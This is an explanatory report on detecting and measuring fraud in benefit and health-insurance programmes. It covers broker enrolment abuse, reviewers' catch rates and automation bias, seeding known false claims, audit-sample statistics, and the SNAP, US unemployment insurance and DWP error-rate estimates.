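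Comparing enrolments with death records catches some of these cases. GAO found over 58,000 Social Security numbers in 2023 that matched records of deceased people. For more than 19,000 of them, the number matched but the name and date of birth did not, which could mean someone had combined a real number with an invented identity. But the Social Security Administration does not guarantee that its death records are accurate, and they sometimes include living people. CMS checks them twice a year, but it ends cover automatically only if the dead person was the only member of the household.

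Matching Social Security numbers against records cannot flag an application that doesn't include one. *Trump admin puts Obamacare Marketplace agents on notice for possible violations* (Cirrone and Mizell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 CMS alleged that 100 insurance agents had submitted applications without Social Security numbers. By October, the government had removed 760,000 people from marketplace plans and then reinstated some of them. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) reports that the government has given few details of how it chose them, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many removals were mistakes.

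### Linking claims through brokers

Claims may also share a broker. CMS found accounts that had searched for 600 to 1,000 people in a day, or submitted more than 800 enrolments, which suggested that several people were sharing one login. A large agency may have innocent reasons for a high total, but a single broker could not plausibly handle 800 customers in a day. In March 2024, CMS began requiring brokers to log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days. Officials then saw a large fall in logins, according to GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026).

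GAO reported in July 2026 that CMS does not verify a customer's consent before a broker acts. Any of the roughly 96,000 registered brokers can open a customer's full record by entering a name and date of birth and stating that the customer agreed. CMS does not tell customers about these searches, and it leaves insurers to notify them of new enrolments. Confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrolments and plan switches more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

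For some changes, CMS requires a three-way call to check with the customer. The call centre identifies the customer by details that a stranger may be able to find, such as name, address and date of birth. CMS officials told GAO that people had posed as customers on these calls.

California, Georgia and New Mexico run their own marketplaces and use one-time passcodes. The customer receives a passcode and gives it to the broker as proof of consent. Officials from two of these states said unauthorised changes were not a significant problem there. The passcodes may be part of the reason, although GAO notes that the states may differ from the federal marketplace in other ways. The federal government has agreed to strengthen its checks and is preparing to require a one-time confirmation, such as a passcode.

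A passcode protects the customer only if it reaches the customer. GAO found the same telephone number or email address on many people's applications, and some appeared to belong to brokers. A broker may have an innocent reason to enter their own address, such as a customer having no email, but a passcode sent there would prove nothing. CMS should therefore check for shared contact details before it relies on passcodes. When someone changes a customer's contact details, CMS currently sends the resulting eligibility notice only to the new contact. Sending it to the old contact as well would give the customer a chance to object.

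## Measuring what human reviewers catch

An agency that sends doubtful claims to human reviewers needs to know how often they recognise false ones. Its logs record who opened a claim, how long they spent on it and what they decided, but not whether the decision was right. The agency can find this out most directly by giving reviewers some cases whose answers it already knows.

### Four measures

Suppose reviewers receive 100 false claims and 900 honest ones, and stop 70 of the false claims and 45 of the honest ones. Their catch rate is 70%. Their false alarm rate, the share of honest claims they stop, is 5%. Both figures are needed, since a reviewer could catch every false claim by refusing everybody. Time per case matters too, because it limits how many claims the same staff can read.

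The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to calculate from the logs, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers reject the right ones. If the software recommends paying 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%. So does a reviewer who rejects 20 honest claims and pays all the false ones. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of zero, but so would an excellent reviewer if the software had made no mistakes.

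Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it predicts will reoffend do so. The officials may well be rubber-stamping its assessments, but careful officials would also agree with it most of the time if it rates most inmates as low risk and is usually right about them.

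A high override rate is no better evidence than a low one that reviewers catch errors. American judges often reject the recommendations of risk-assessment tools, but in their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found limited evidence on when overriding them improves or worsens decisions.

### Call workers who corrected a wrong score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a fault in software used by the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's workers decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation. Since August 2016, the software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If it predicts that a child is very likely to be removed from home, it labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override the label.

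For a time, database errors fed the software false zeros, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to work out what the software should have shown and compare it with the workers' decisions. Workers screened in 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake.

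The difference was larger when the software had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they screened in later received services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions seem justified. They were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

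The workers had information that the score lacked. They heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the software was reading zeros. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped, but they could not test it because they studied past decisions.

A false claim would probably be harder to recognise than the effects of a database fault. The fault corrupted the score but did not affect the workers' other evidence, whereas someone who shapes a claim to get a low score may also have written the documents that the reviewer reads.

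University admissions officers also seem to rely mostly on their own judgement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at a selective American university in which officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications. The models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale, yet seeing the more favourable score made little difference to the decision. Officers who give a score little weight are hard to mislead with it, but they also gain little from it. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment could not show whether officers would notice a mistake.

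### People who followed wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or may act on a flag that is wrong. A benefit agency then pays a false claim or refuses an honest claimant.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how American teenagers had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager and a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. The 184 participants who could change the recommendations changed 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentile points and 64% of those with smaller errors. They also made smaller changes to the badly wrong recommendations. Their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 points, slightly worse than the 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendations.

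This is weak evidence about caseworkers because the participants saw only the facts that the model had used. The model's worst errors probably concerned teenagers whose results did not fit their profiles, which nobody could have known from the profiles. But many reviewers are in the same position if their screens show only the facts that the software has already used.

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help residents apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

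Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the answers right, and those with the best chatbots got 76%. But on a harder set of questions, where unaided caseworkers scored 38%, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. That set had only four easy questions, and on those a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Caseworkers with suggestions took about as long per question as those without (37 and 38 seconds), so they do not seem to have spent extra time checking the suggestions.

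The caseworkers also could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Caseworkers reported following the chatbot's suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement with it did not vary significantly with its quality, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about the chatbot from the override rate. Some overrides were also mistakes, since caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

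Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested software that helps people check requests for a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most, but not all, of the software's wrong recommendations, and its advice helped them on balance.

### Explanations for fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers catch more fraud when the software explains its scores. They used three professional fraud analysts and past transactions from a large online retailer. The retailer's software approves or declines most payments itself and leaves the uncertain ones, about 15% of which are fraudulent, to analysts.

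The analysts judged 500 transactions in each condition. The real explanations listed the six fields that had most affected the score. For comparison, the researchers tried fake explanations that listed random fields, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 seconds |
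| Transaction and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 seconds |
| Score and a real explanation (three methods) | 38.4% to 40.5% | 8.0% to 12.1% | 58 to 67 seconds |
| Score and random fields | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant fields | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 seconds |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate without changing how much fraud they caught. Explanations slowed them down again and brought no significant improvement. The catch rate was about ten points lower with explanations, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the gap could be chance. Analysts nevertheless felt more confident with an explanation, and were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. All three analysts saw the conditions in roughly the same order, so practice may account for some of the differences.

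Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because the analysts' accuracy ranged from 77% to 83%, while approving every payment would have scored 85%. The mix of cases also matters. The same analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), in which half the transactions were fraudulent and seeing the score lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. An agency that tests reviewers on an artificial mix could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its own queue.

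Fuller explanations may do more harm when the software is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a mistaken model's evidence, reasoning and judgements together did significantly worse than unaided raters. The drop was smaller and not significant when the model gave only its overall judgement, or no judgement. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from another model's result. The agent's coherent reasons for doing so created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

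### Why people miss rare cases

About one payment in seven in the analysts' queue was fraudulent. The share may be much smaller in other queues, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1% of them.

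Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, which used material such as medical scans, simulated baggage and arrays of letters. When targets became rare, people became readier to answer "nothing there". Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Researchers separate the two with a pair of formulas:

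*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*k* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts each into a position on the normal curve. *d′* is the reviewer's ability, and *k* is their reluctance to report a target. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of false claims and wrongly stops 10% of honest ones. If *k* rises by 0.5 while *d′* stays the same, the catch rate falls to 51% and the false alarm rate to 4%. The reviewer is as skilled as before but needs more evidence before reporting a claim. Training in recognising forgeries might not do much to reduce that reluctance.

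Professional searchers were not reliably less affected than novices by how rare the targets were. Feedback after every case made the effect larger, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, so the published average may be too high. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

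In all these experiments, people looked for something in an image. A caseworker who reads months of honest claims may come to expect honesty in the same way, but an agency would have to measure this to confirm it.

### Seeding false claims

A seeded case is a false case with a known answer that the agency places in reviewers' normal queue to measure their catch rate. Airports in many countries do something similar. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag and tells the screeners who spot it that it was a test, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe. A benefit agency could work like this:

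1. Choose the types of false claim from the threat model, including those that reviewers seem most likely to miss.
2. Write several cases of each type about invented people. Ask someone else to confirm that a reviewer could expose each one with the records available.
3. Write some honest cases too, a few of them unusual, to measure false alarms.
4. Tell reviewers that seeding takes place, but not which cases are seeded. Give those cases ordinary reference numbers and attachments, and release them at ordinary times.
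5. Stop each seeded case after the reviewer decides, before it leads to a payment, a letter or a report to another agency.
6. Score the results by type of gap, and tell reviewers the answers when the round is over.

If neither the file nor any other record reviewers can consult would expose a type of false claim, the agency can estimate the catch rate for that type at zero without a test.

The agency should add enough staff hours to cover the seeded cases, or honest claimants will wait longer. It should also control every address, employer and telephone number in those cases, because a suspicious reviewer might otherwise investigate a real person. Finally, it must keep seeded cases out of its statistics and the scoring model's training data, which at DWP includes caseworkers' decisions.

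Seeding measures only what reviewers catch among the cases they receive. A covert test starts with an application, so it also measures whether routing sends the case to reviewers.

### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded false claims. The best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different number. With *n* cases and an observed rate *p*, one standard way to calculate a 95% interval is

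[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is now a fixed number, 1.96. For 70 out of 100, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. The agency should not celebrate if the next round gives 74%.

An average can also hide a type of claim that reviewers never catch. This is how the 70 might break down at the imaginary city that pays housing benefit:

| Type of seeded claim | Seeded | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
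|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 40 | 38 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Two households claiming for one flat | 30 | 25 | 83% | 66% to 93% |
| Payslip with an altered total | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Invented tenancy that a landlord confirms | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

The reviewers missed all ten invented tenancies, but this does not prove that they never catch one. It would take 73 misses in a row to bring the upper end of the interval for their catch rate down to 5%. The city can ask the reviewers how they handled the ten cases without waiting for more results, and it may learn that none of them looked up who owned the property.

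The overall catch rate of 70% depends on the mix of cases the team chose to write. If invented tenancies made up 40% of the real false claims, altered payslips 30%, shared flats 20% and contradictory documents 10%, the same reviewers would catch about 37%. Attackers who notice which claims get paid will switch to the types near the bottom of the table, and the real catch rate will fall even though the reviewers are working as before.

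Each reviewer sees too few seeded cases to be judged individually. A reviewer who catches two out of five could have a true catch rate anywhere between 12% and 77%.

### Seeding too many

Adding seeded cases to measure what reviewers catch also changes what they catch. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When they mixed in extra trials that contained a T, and told students the answer after each extra one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. A later experiment suggested that the feedback did not cause the improvement. The extra trials seem to have helped by making Ts appear more common.

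The benefit did not spread to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O, but the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew students' gaze towards shapes like the one they had seen most often. An agency that seeds mainly forged payslips may therefore train its reviewers to look at payslips, and learn little about how well they catch anything else.

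Suppose reviewers see 3,000 claims a month, of which 90 are false. Adding 100 seeded false claims in one month would raise the share of false claims from 3% to about 6%. Reviewers would probably become more suspicious, so the test would overstate their usual catch rate. They might also wrongly flag more honest claims. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection but also raised false alarms, although Becker and colleagues found no such increase. If the agency spread the same 100 cases over a year, the share would rise only to about 3.3%.

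An agency could plant many false claims among the real ones to keep reviewers alert. It would then need to include every important type of false claim, and it could not use the results to measure how reviewers normally perform.

### Changing the reviewer's task

Recording the reviewer's judgement before showing them the score is the change with the best experimental support. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed experiments including one on recognising fake reviews, found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller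 parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

A first judgement offers less protection if the reviewer can revise it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who guessed first and then saw a language model's guess shifted towards it but were no more accurate overall. The agency should therefore keep the first judgement and send any disagreement with the software to someone else. Hiding the score altogether, as DWP does, is simpler. The retailer's fraud analysts caught at least as much fraud when they saw the score, but all the transactions had middling scores, so the scores gave them little guidance.

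A second reviewer who does not know the first one's decision is the next most promising remedy, but it takes twice the staff time. If two reviewers each caught 70% of false claims and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. At the imaginary city, they would catch about 81 of the 100 seeded claims, even if their misses were unrelated within each type of claim, because both would struggle with the same types. The second reviewer would catch no additional invented tenancies. If either reviewer could stop a claim, a false alarm rate of 5% could rise to nearly 10%.

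According to Becker and colleagues, some experiments found that searching in pairs reduced the rare-target effect and others did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved, so an agency that already uses two reviewers should insert known cases mainly to measure what its reviewers catch.

Access to source data probably explains much of the Allegheny result, and a second reviewer cannot make up for not having it. The evidence is observational, though, and the kind of source matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with help from a language model that cited its sources. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they thought the citations did not support it, but only 35% when they thought at least one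 did. A citation the software chose may make its mistake more convincing. A property register or payroll record that the reviewer looks up independently is a better check.

The way a system asks for a decision can encourage reviewers to examine the case. RisCanvi's users choose between two buttons, one to confirm the assessment and one to change it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that people can satisfy such a system without understanding anything. He proposes that every important decision should come with a record of what would have changed the decision. For example, a housing officer might have to enter the registered owner's name before approving a tenancy. This is only a proposal, but seeded cases would show whether it works.

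Lower caseloads have the weakest direct evidence of helping. California's two reviewers clearly needed more than a minute per claim. But in experiments on rare targets, forcing people to answer more slowly did not stop them from missing targets, so extra time may help little unless reviewers have something useful to do with it.

Extra staff are also hard to find. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that Missouri's social services department had 200 to 300 people handling food-assistance calls and interviews, but estimated that it needed more than 400 to answer calls alone. In one month of 2023, the department refused half of all applicants because they had not completed an interview. If an agency like that moved staff from its telephone lines to fraud review, some eligible people would lose their benefits because nobody answered the phone.

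## Auditing a sample of approved cases

To learn how many of the claims its software approved without review are false, an agency has to check some of them after the decision. It can do this with an audit sample, a set of cases selected at random with known probabilities and examined in depth.

### Why flagged cases are not enough

Any agency that investigates fraud already has checked cases, but it chose most of them because they looked suspicious. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the true answer for a past case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions leave the true outcome of some cases unknown. A court that keeps a defendant in jail before trial, for example, cannot observe whether that person would have reoffended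 if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies with the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, lending and financial auditing.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that when software blocks a card payment, nobody verifies whether it was really fraudulent. A benefit agency usually lacks this information about the claims it approves, because it investigates only the claims it flags and pays the others.

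Suppose an agency receives 500 false claims that hide earnings and 500 that invent a tenancy. Its model flags 300 of the hidden earnings but only 10 of the invented tenancies, and investigators confirm all 310. If the agency then retrains the model and treats every unflagged claim as honest, the training data will contain 10 invented tenancies marked false and 490 marked honest. The new model will probably give invented tenancies even lower scores than the old one. Hidden earnings will also make up 97% of the fraud the agency has detected, so a manager might reasonably move more investigators to earnings.

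If an agency leaves unflagged claims out of the training data, it avoids the false labels but still has no outcomes for those claims. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child abuse hotline that learns outcomes only for the reports its workers choose to investigate. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse than when all the outcomes were available. Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such methods often cannot deal with selective labels. An agency that has never examined a certain kind of claim has no examples of it to weight more heavily.

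### How many cases to examine

An agency may only want to know whether a kind of false claim exists among its approvals. If a share *p* of approved claims is false, and auditors examine *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 0.5% of approvals are false, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if auditors examine 600 approvals and find nothing wrong, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 200 is false. It can't conclude much about rarer fraud. If one approval in 1,000 is false, a sample of 600 will contain no false claims more often than not, and the agency would need to sample about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including one.

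Estimating the share takes more work than finding one example. The number of cases needed is roughly

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *z* is again 1.96 and *d* is the margin of error. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, the agency needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 7,300. The agency has to guess *p* before it starts, and a low guess will leave it with too small a sample.

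The number of cases to audit barely depends on the size of the programme. An agency with 50,000 approvals would need about 1,760 cases for the one-point margin, and an agency with five million would need about 1,825. Auditing therefore costs a small town much more, relative to its size, than it costs a national programme.

### Auditing risky claims more heavily

Because auditors' time is limited, managers will want to focus on claims where fraud seems likely. They can do this without biasing the estimate if every approved claim has some chance of being selected and the agency knows that chance. For example, an agency that has approved 10,000 claims, 1,000 of which its model rated as high risk, might audit one in five of the high-risk claims and one in 50 of the rest.

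| Group | Approved | Audited | Found false | Approvals each audited case represents | Estimated false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Low risk | 9,000 | 180 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 380 | 23 | | 250 |

The auditors found false claims in 23 of the 380 cases they opened, or 6.1%. After weighting, the estimate for all approved cases is 250 false approvals, or 2.5%. By that estimate, most of the false approvals were in the low-risk group, where the auditors found only three. A manager who relied on the raw count would have looked for nearly all the fraud outside the low-risk group.

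The raw count was too high here, but it could as easily have been too low. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and auditors examine every case above 0.5 and a small share of the rest. If that share is 10%, the plain average of the audited outcomes is 0.70 when outcomes rise with the score and 0.30 when they fall as the score rises, although the true average is 0.5 either way.

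The estimate of 150 is imprecise because it depends on only three cases. The interval formula used for seeded cases gives a range of about 50 to 430 false approvals in the low-risk group and about 65 to 150 in the high-risk group. One more false claim in the low-risk audit would have added 50 to the estimated total. If the agency had drawn its 380 cases at random from all 10,000 approvals, it would have expected to find only nine or ten false claims, but its estimate of the total would have been slightly more precise. Auditing risky claims more heavily is a good way to recover money, but an agency that mainly wants to measure the problem should draw more of its sample from the claims that look safe.

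### When auditors miss false claims

The calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every false claim they open. If they catch only 60%, the true number of false approvals is 250 / 0.6, or about 417, and the true rate is 4.2%. The chance of finding a rare fraud also falls. With *p* = 0.5%, auditors checking a sample of 600 would find at least one fraud about 84% of the time, and the agency would need to sample nearly 1,000 cases to get back to 95%.

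A single catch rate may not be enough for this correction. If auditors catch 80% of the false claims in the high-risk group but only 40% in the low-risk group, where the claims look more ordinary, the total is 125 + 375 = 500. Auditors also make the opposite mistake. If *q* is the weighted rate that they report, *c* their catch rate and *f* their false alarm rate, the corrected rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

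With *q* = 2.5%, *c* = 60% and *f* = 1%, this gives 2.5% again. The two kinds of mistake cancel out because honest claims are so numerous that wrongly calling 1% of them false makes up for missing 40% of the false ones. The total would be right, but about two in five of the claims the auditors called false would be honest.

An agency can estimate *c* and *f* by giving its auditors seeded cases, as it would with ordinary reviewers. It can also give them better evidence. The International Public Sector Fraud Forum's *Fraud Loss Measurement Framework*, a guide for public bodies, recommends testing a representative sample against independent sources and judging each case on the balance of probabilities. It doesn't require auditors to prove intent, which may need investigative powers they lack. In one of its examples, a person receives a grant for a particular model of disability equipment, buys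 a cheaper one, and says on the telephone that it was an honest mistake, which leaves the motive unclear even though there was clearly an overpayment.

The Forum argues that the agency should fix the process whether the error was honest or deliberate, since a route that lets an honest mistake through would also let a lie through. This is right about the repair but less helpful for forecasting, because people who cheat, unlike those who make honest mistakes, may change their behaviour when a control changes. An agency should therefore record suspected intent where it can, even if many cases remain unclassified.

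### Three national programmes

Governments have measured wrong payments by random sampling for decades. The American figures below come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) and the Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*, and the British figures come from DWP.

| | SNAP (food assistance) | US unemployment insurance | British benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | About 50,000 a year | About 24,000 a year | 13,043 for 2025-26 |
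| Latest error rate | 10.62% (fiscal 2025) | 13.14% (fiscal 2025) | 3.2% overpaid, 0.4% underpaid (2025-26) |
| Amount | $10.1 billion | $4.95 billion | £9.9 billion overpaid, £1.2 billion underpaid |

These rates cannot be used to rank the three systems. Nearly half of British benefit spending goes on the State Pension, which has simple rules and an overpayment rate of 0.2%. The rate is 8.5% for Universal Credit, which, like the American food programme, depends on income and household. Both American rates include underpayments as well as overpayments.

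### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP benefits. State auditors reread each household's file, interview the household again and check its circumstances against other sources. Federal staff then review about half of those cases again, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*.

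USDA uses the second review to correct the state's figures. The formula, set out in the federal regulations on eCFR, has the form

*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers at USDA find in the cases they re-review, *x* is what the state found in those same cases, and *X* is what the state found in its whole sample. The number *b* describes how closely federal findings follow the state's. Suppose a state finds an average of $18 per household overall and $17 in the re-reviewed cases, where federal reviewers find $20. If *b* is 0.9, the corrected average is 20 + 0.9 × (18 − 17) = $20.90. The correction accounts for errors that the state missed and federal reviewers found, but not for errors that both missed, such as a forged payslip that deceived them both.

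States have a reason to find few errors because USDA judges them by the results of these reviews. In 2015, USDA's inspector general found the process vulnerable. Some states had used outside consultants and review committees to soften individual findings instead of improving their decisions. USDA's *SNAP QC Update* reports that the department withheld performance bonuses and expected to assign its own error rates to states with biased practices. USDA now requires a corrective plan from any state that completes less than 98% of its required reviews, which makes it harder for states to leave out awkward cases.

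States will soon have a stronger incentive to lower their error rates. A law passed in 2025 makes states with error rates of 6% or more pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their SNAP benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. All but 10 states were over 6% in fiscal 2025, according to Grocery Dive, a trade publication. Two thirds of states face penalties of more than $100 million a year, according to Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026). Federal rules provide a separate error rate for wrongly refusing or ending a household's benefits, and the same analysis notes that states pay no penalty for those errors. A state could therefore lower the error rate that determines its penalty by turning away applicants whose circumstances are hard to verify.

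*State-Reported Summary Data, Active Cases* (2026), published by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), appears to put the national rate at 9.58%, based on states' own findings for the part of fiscal 2026 available by early August. Only the federal review can show how much of that fall is real.

The SNAP error rate does not measure fraud, and USDA describes most of the errors as unintentional. Auditors check whether a household was eligible and received the right amount, so they would not notice if someone then sold the benefits for cash at a shop or stole them from the household's card. They also ignore small errors ($56 or less in fiscal 2024). Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025) gives a rough idea of the mix of error and fraud. Of the overpayments that states tried to recover in fiscal 2021, $352 million came from recipients' errors, $85 million from agencies'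 errors and $54 million from fraud by recipients. These figures cover only overpayments that states had discovered, so fraud's real share could be larger.

### Unemployment insurance

The American unemployment programme samples 480 cases a year from most states and 360 from the ten with the smallest workloads, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. Together these cases give a precise national error rate, but the estimate for each state is rough. At an error rate of 13%, 480 cases give a margin of about three percentage points either way. If a particular fraud accounted for one payment in 1,000, a state's whole yearly sample would have only about a 38% chance of including an example.

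This programme's measurements cover people whom the state turned away, unlike the SNAP payment error rate. States take separate samples of refusals based on past earnings, on how the job ended, and on other grounds. Each state examines at least 150 of each kind, according to the Department of Labor's *Attachment B-5*. An agency that tightens its fraud controls could use such a sample to check whether it is refusing more eligible people than before.

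The sample covers only the three largest permanent programmes, so the official error rate left out the emergency programmes of the pandemic. The rate fell from 10.61% to 9.17% in fiscal 2020, as fraudsters were taking billions from one of those programmes, the new Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. The reporting period also probably ended before much of the fraud. The rate then rose to 21.52% in fiscal 2022, by which time the emergency programmes had closed.

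The department later made a one-off estimate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and now reports an improper payment rate of 18.53% for the program, about half the 35.9% mentioned earlier. The difference may come from payments that investigators could not classify, which the department reports separately from improper ones. An audit done years later will leave many payments unclassified, because employers close and claimants move.

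### Britain's yearly estimate

For most of the benefits it measures, DWP draws a simple random sample of the claims being paid. For 2025-26 it examined 3,998 Universal Credit claims, or 0.07% of the total. Its reviewers first compare the claimant's records across government systems, then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and ask for evidence. For benefits that depend on income and savings, they require statements for all the claimant's bank accounts. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that a case can count as fraud in these figures without being proved beyond reasonable doubt, as a prosecution would require.

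Even a sample of several thousand claims leaves much uncertainty about how much money was overpaid. The estimated overpayment rate on Universal Credit fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year. That percentage point is worth about £790 million at current spending, but the fall was not statistically significant. The fall in fraud through undeclared earnings from work, from 2.2% of spending to 1.5%, was statistically significant.

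When claimants don't answer or don't send what DWP asks for, DWP suspends and eventually ends their benefit, and it counts the whole award as fraud. This is a sensible guess for a claimant who doesn't exist, but others may be ill, confused or afraid of officials. DWP looks at these cases again after four months, and it recently began removing the assumed fraud when people return to Universal Credit and prove their circumstances. That change cut the 2024-25 estimate by £130 million.

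The treatment of missing answers can matter more than the size of the sample. In the example with 10,000 approvals, suppose that three of the 180 people in the low-risk audit had made false claims and another nine had not replied. The estimate for that group is 150 false approvals if the agency counts the nine as honest, and 600 if it counts their claims as false. An agency should publish both figures, or at least say which assumption it made.

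DWP also drops some sampled claims before the review and replaces most of them from a reserve list. It dropped 2,315 this time. The most common reason, which applied to 1,275 claims, was that the department had recently acted on the claim or planned to, sometimes because another team was reviewing it. If those other teams pick suspicious claims, the replacements may include somewhat less fraud than the claims they replace.

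The estimate leaves out several kinds of loss that matter for deliberate fraud:

- Advances are outside it altogether, because DWP does not treat them as benefit payments. Its separate estimate of fraud and error on Universal Credit advances for 2025-26 runs from £20 million to £90 million.
- Claims that last only a few weeks end before DWP can draw and prepare a sample.
- Cash wages that never pass through a bank account leave nothing on the statements. DWP expects the effect to be minimal.
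- Reviewers do not check the extra amount that about two million Universal Credit households receive because of ill health.
- Benefits that account for about 2% of spending have never had a review, and DWP assumes a rate for them.

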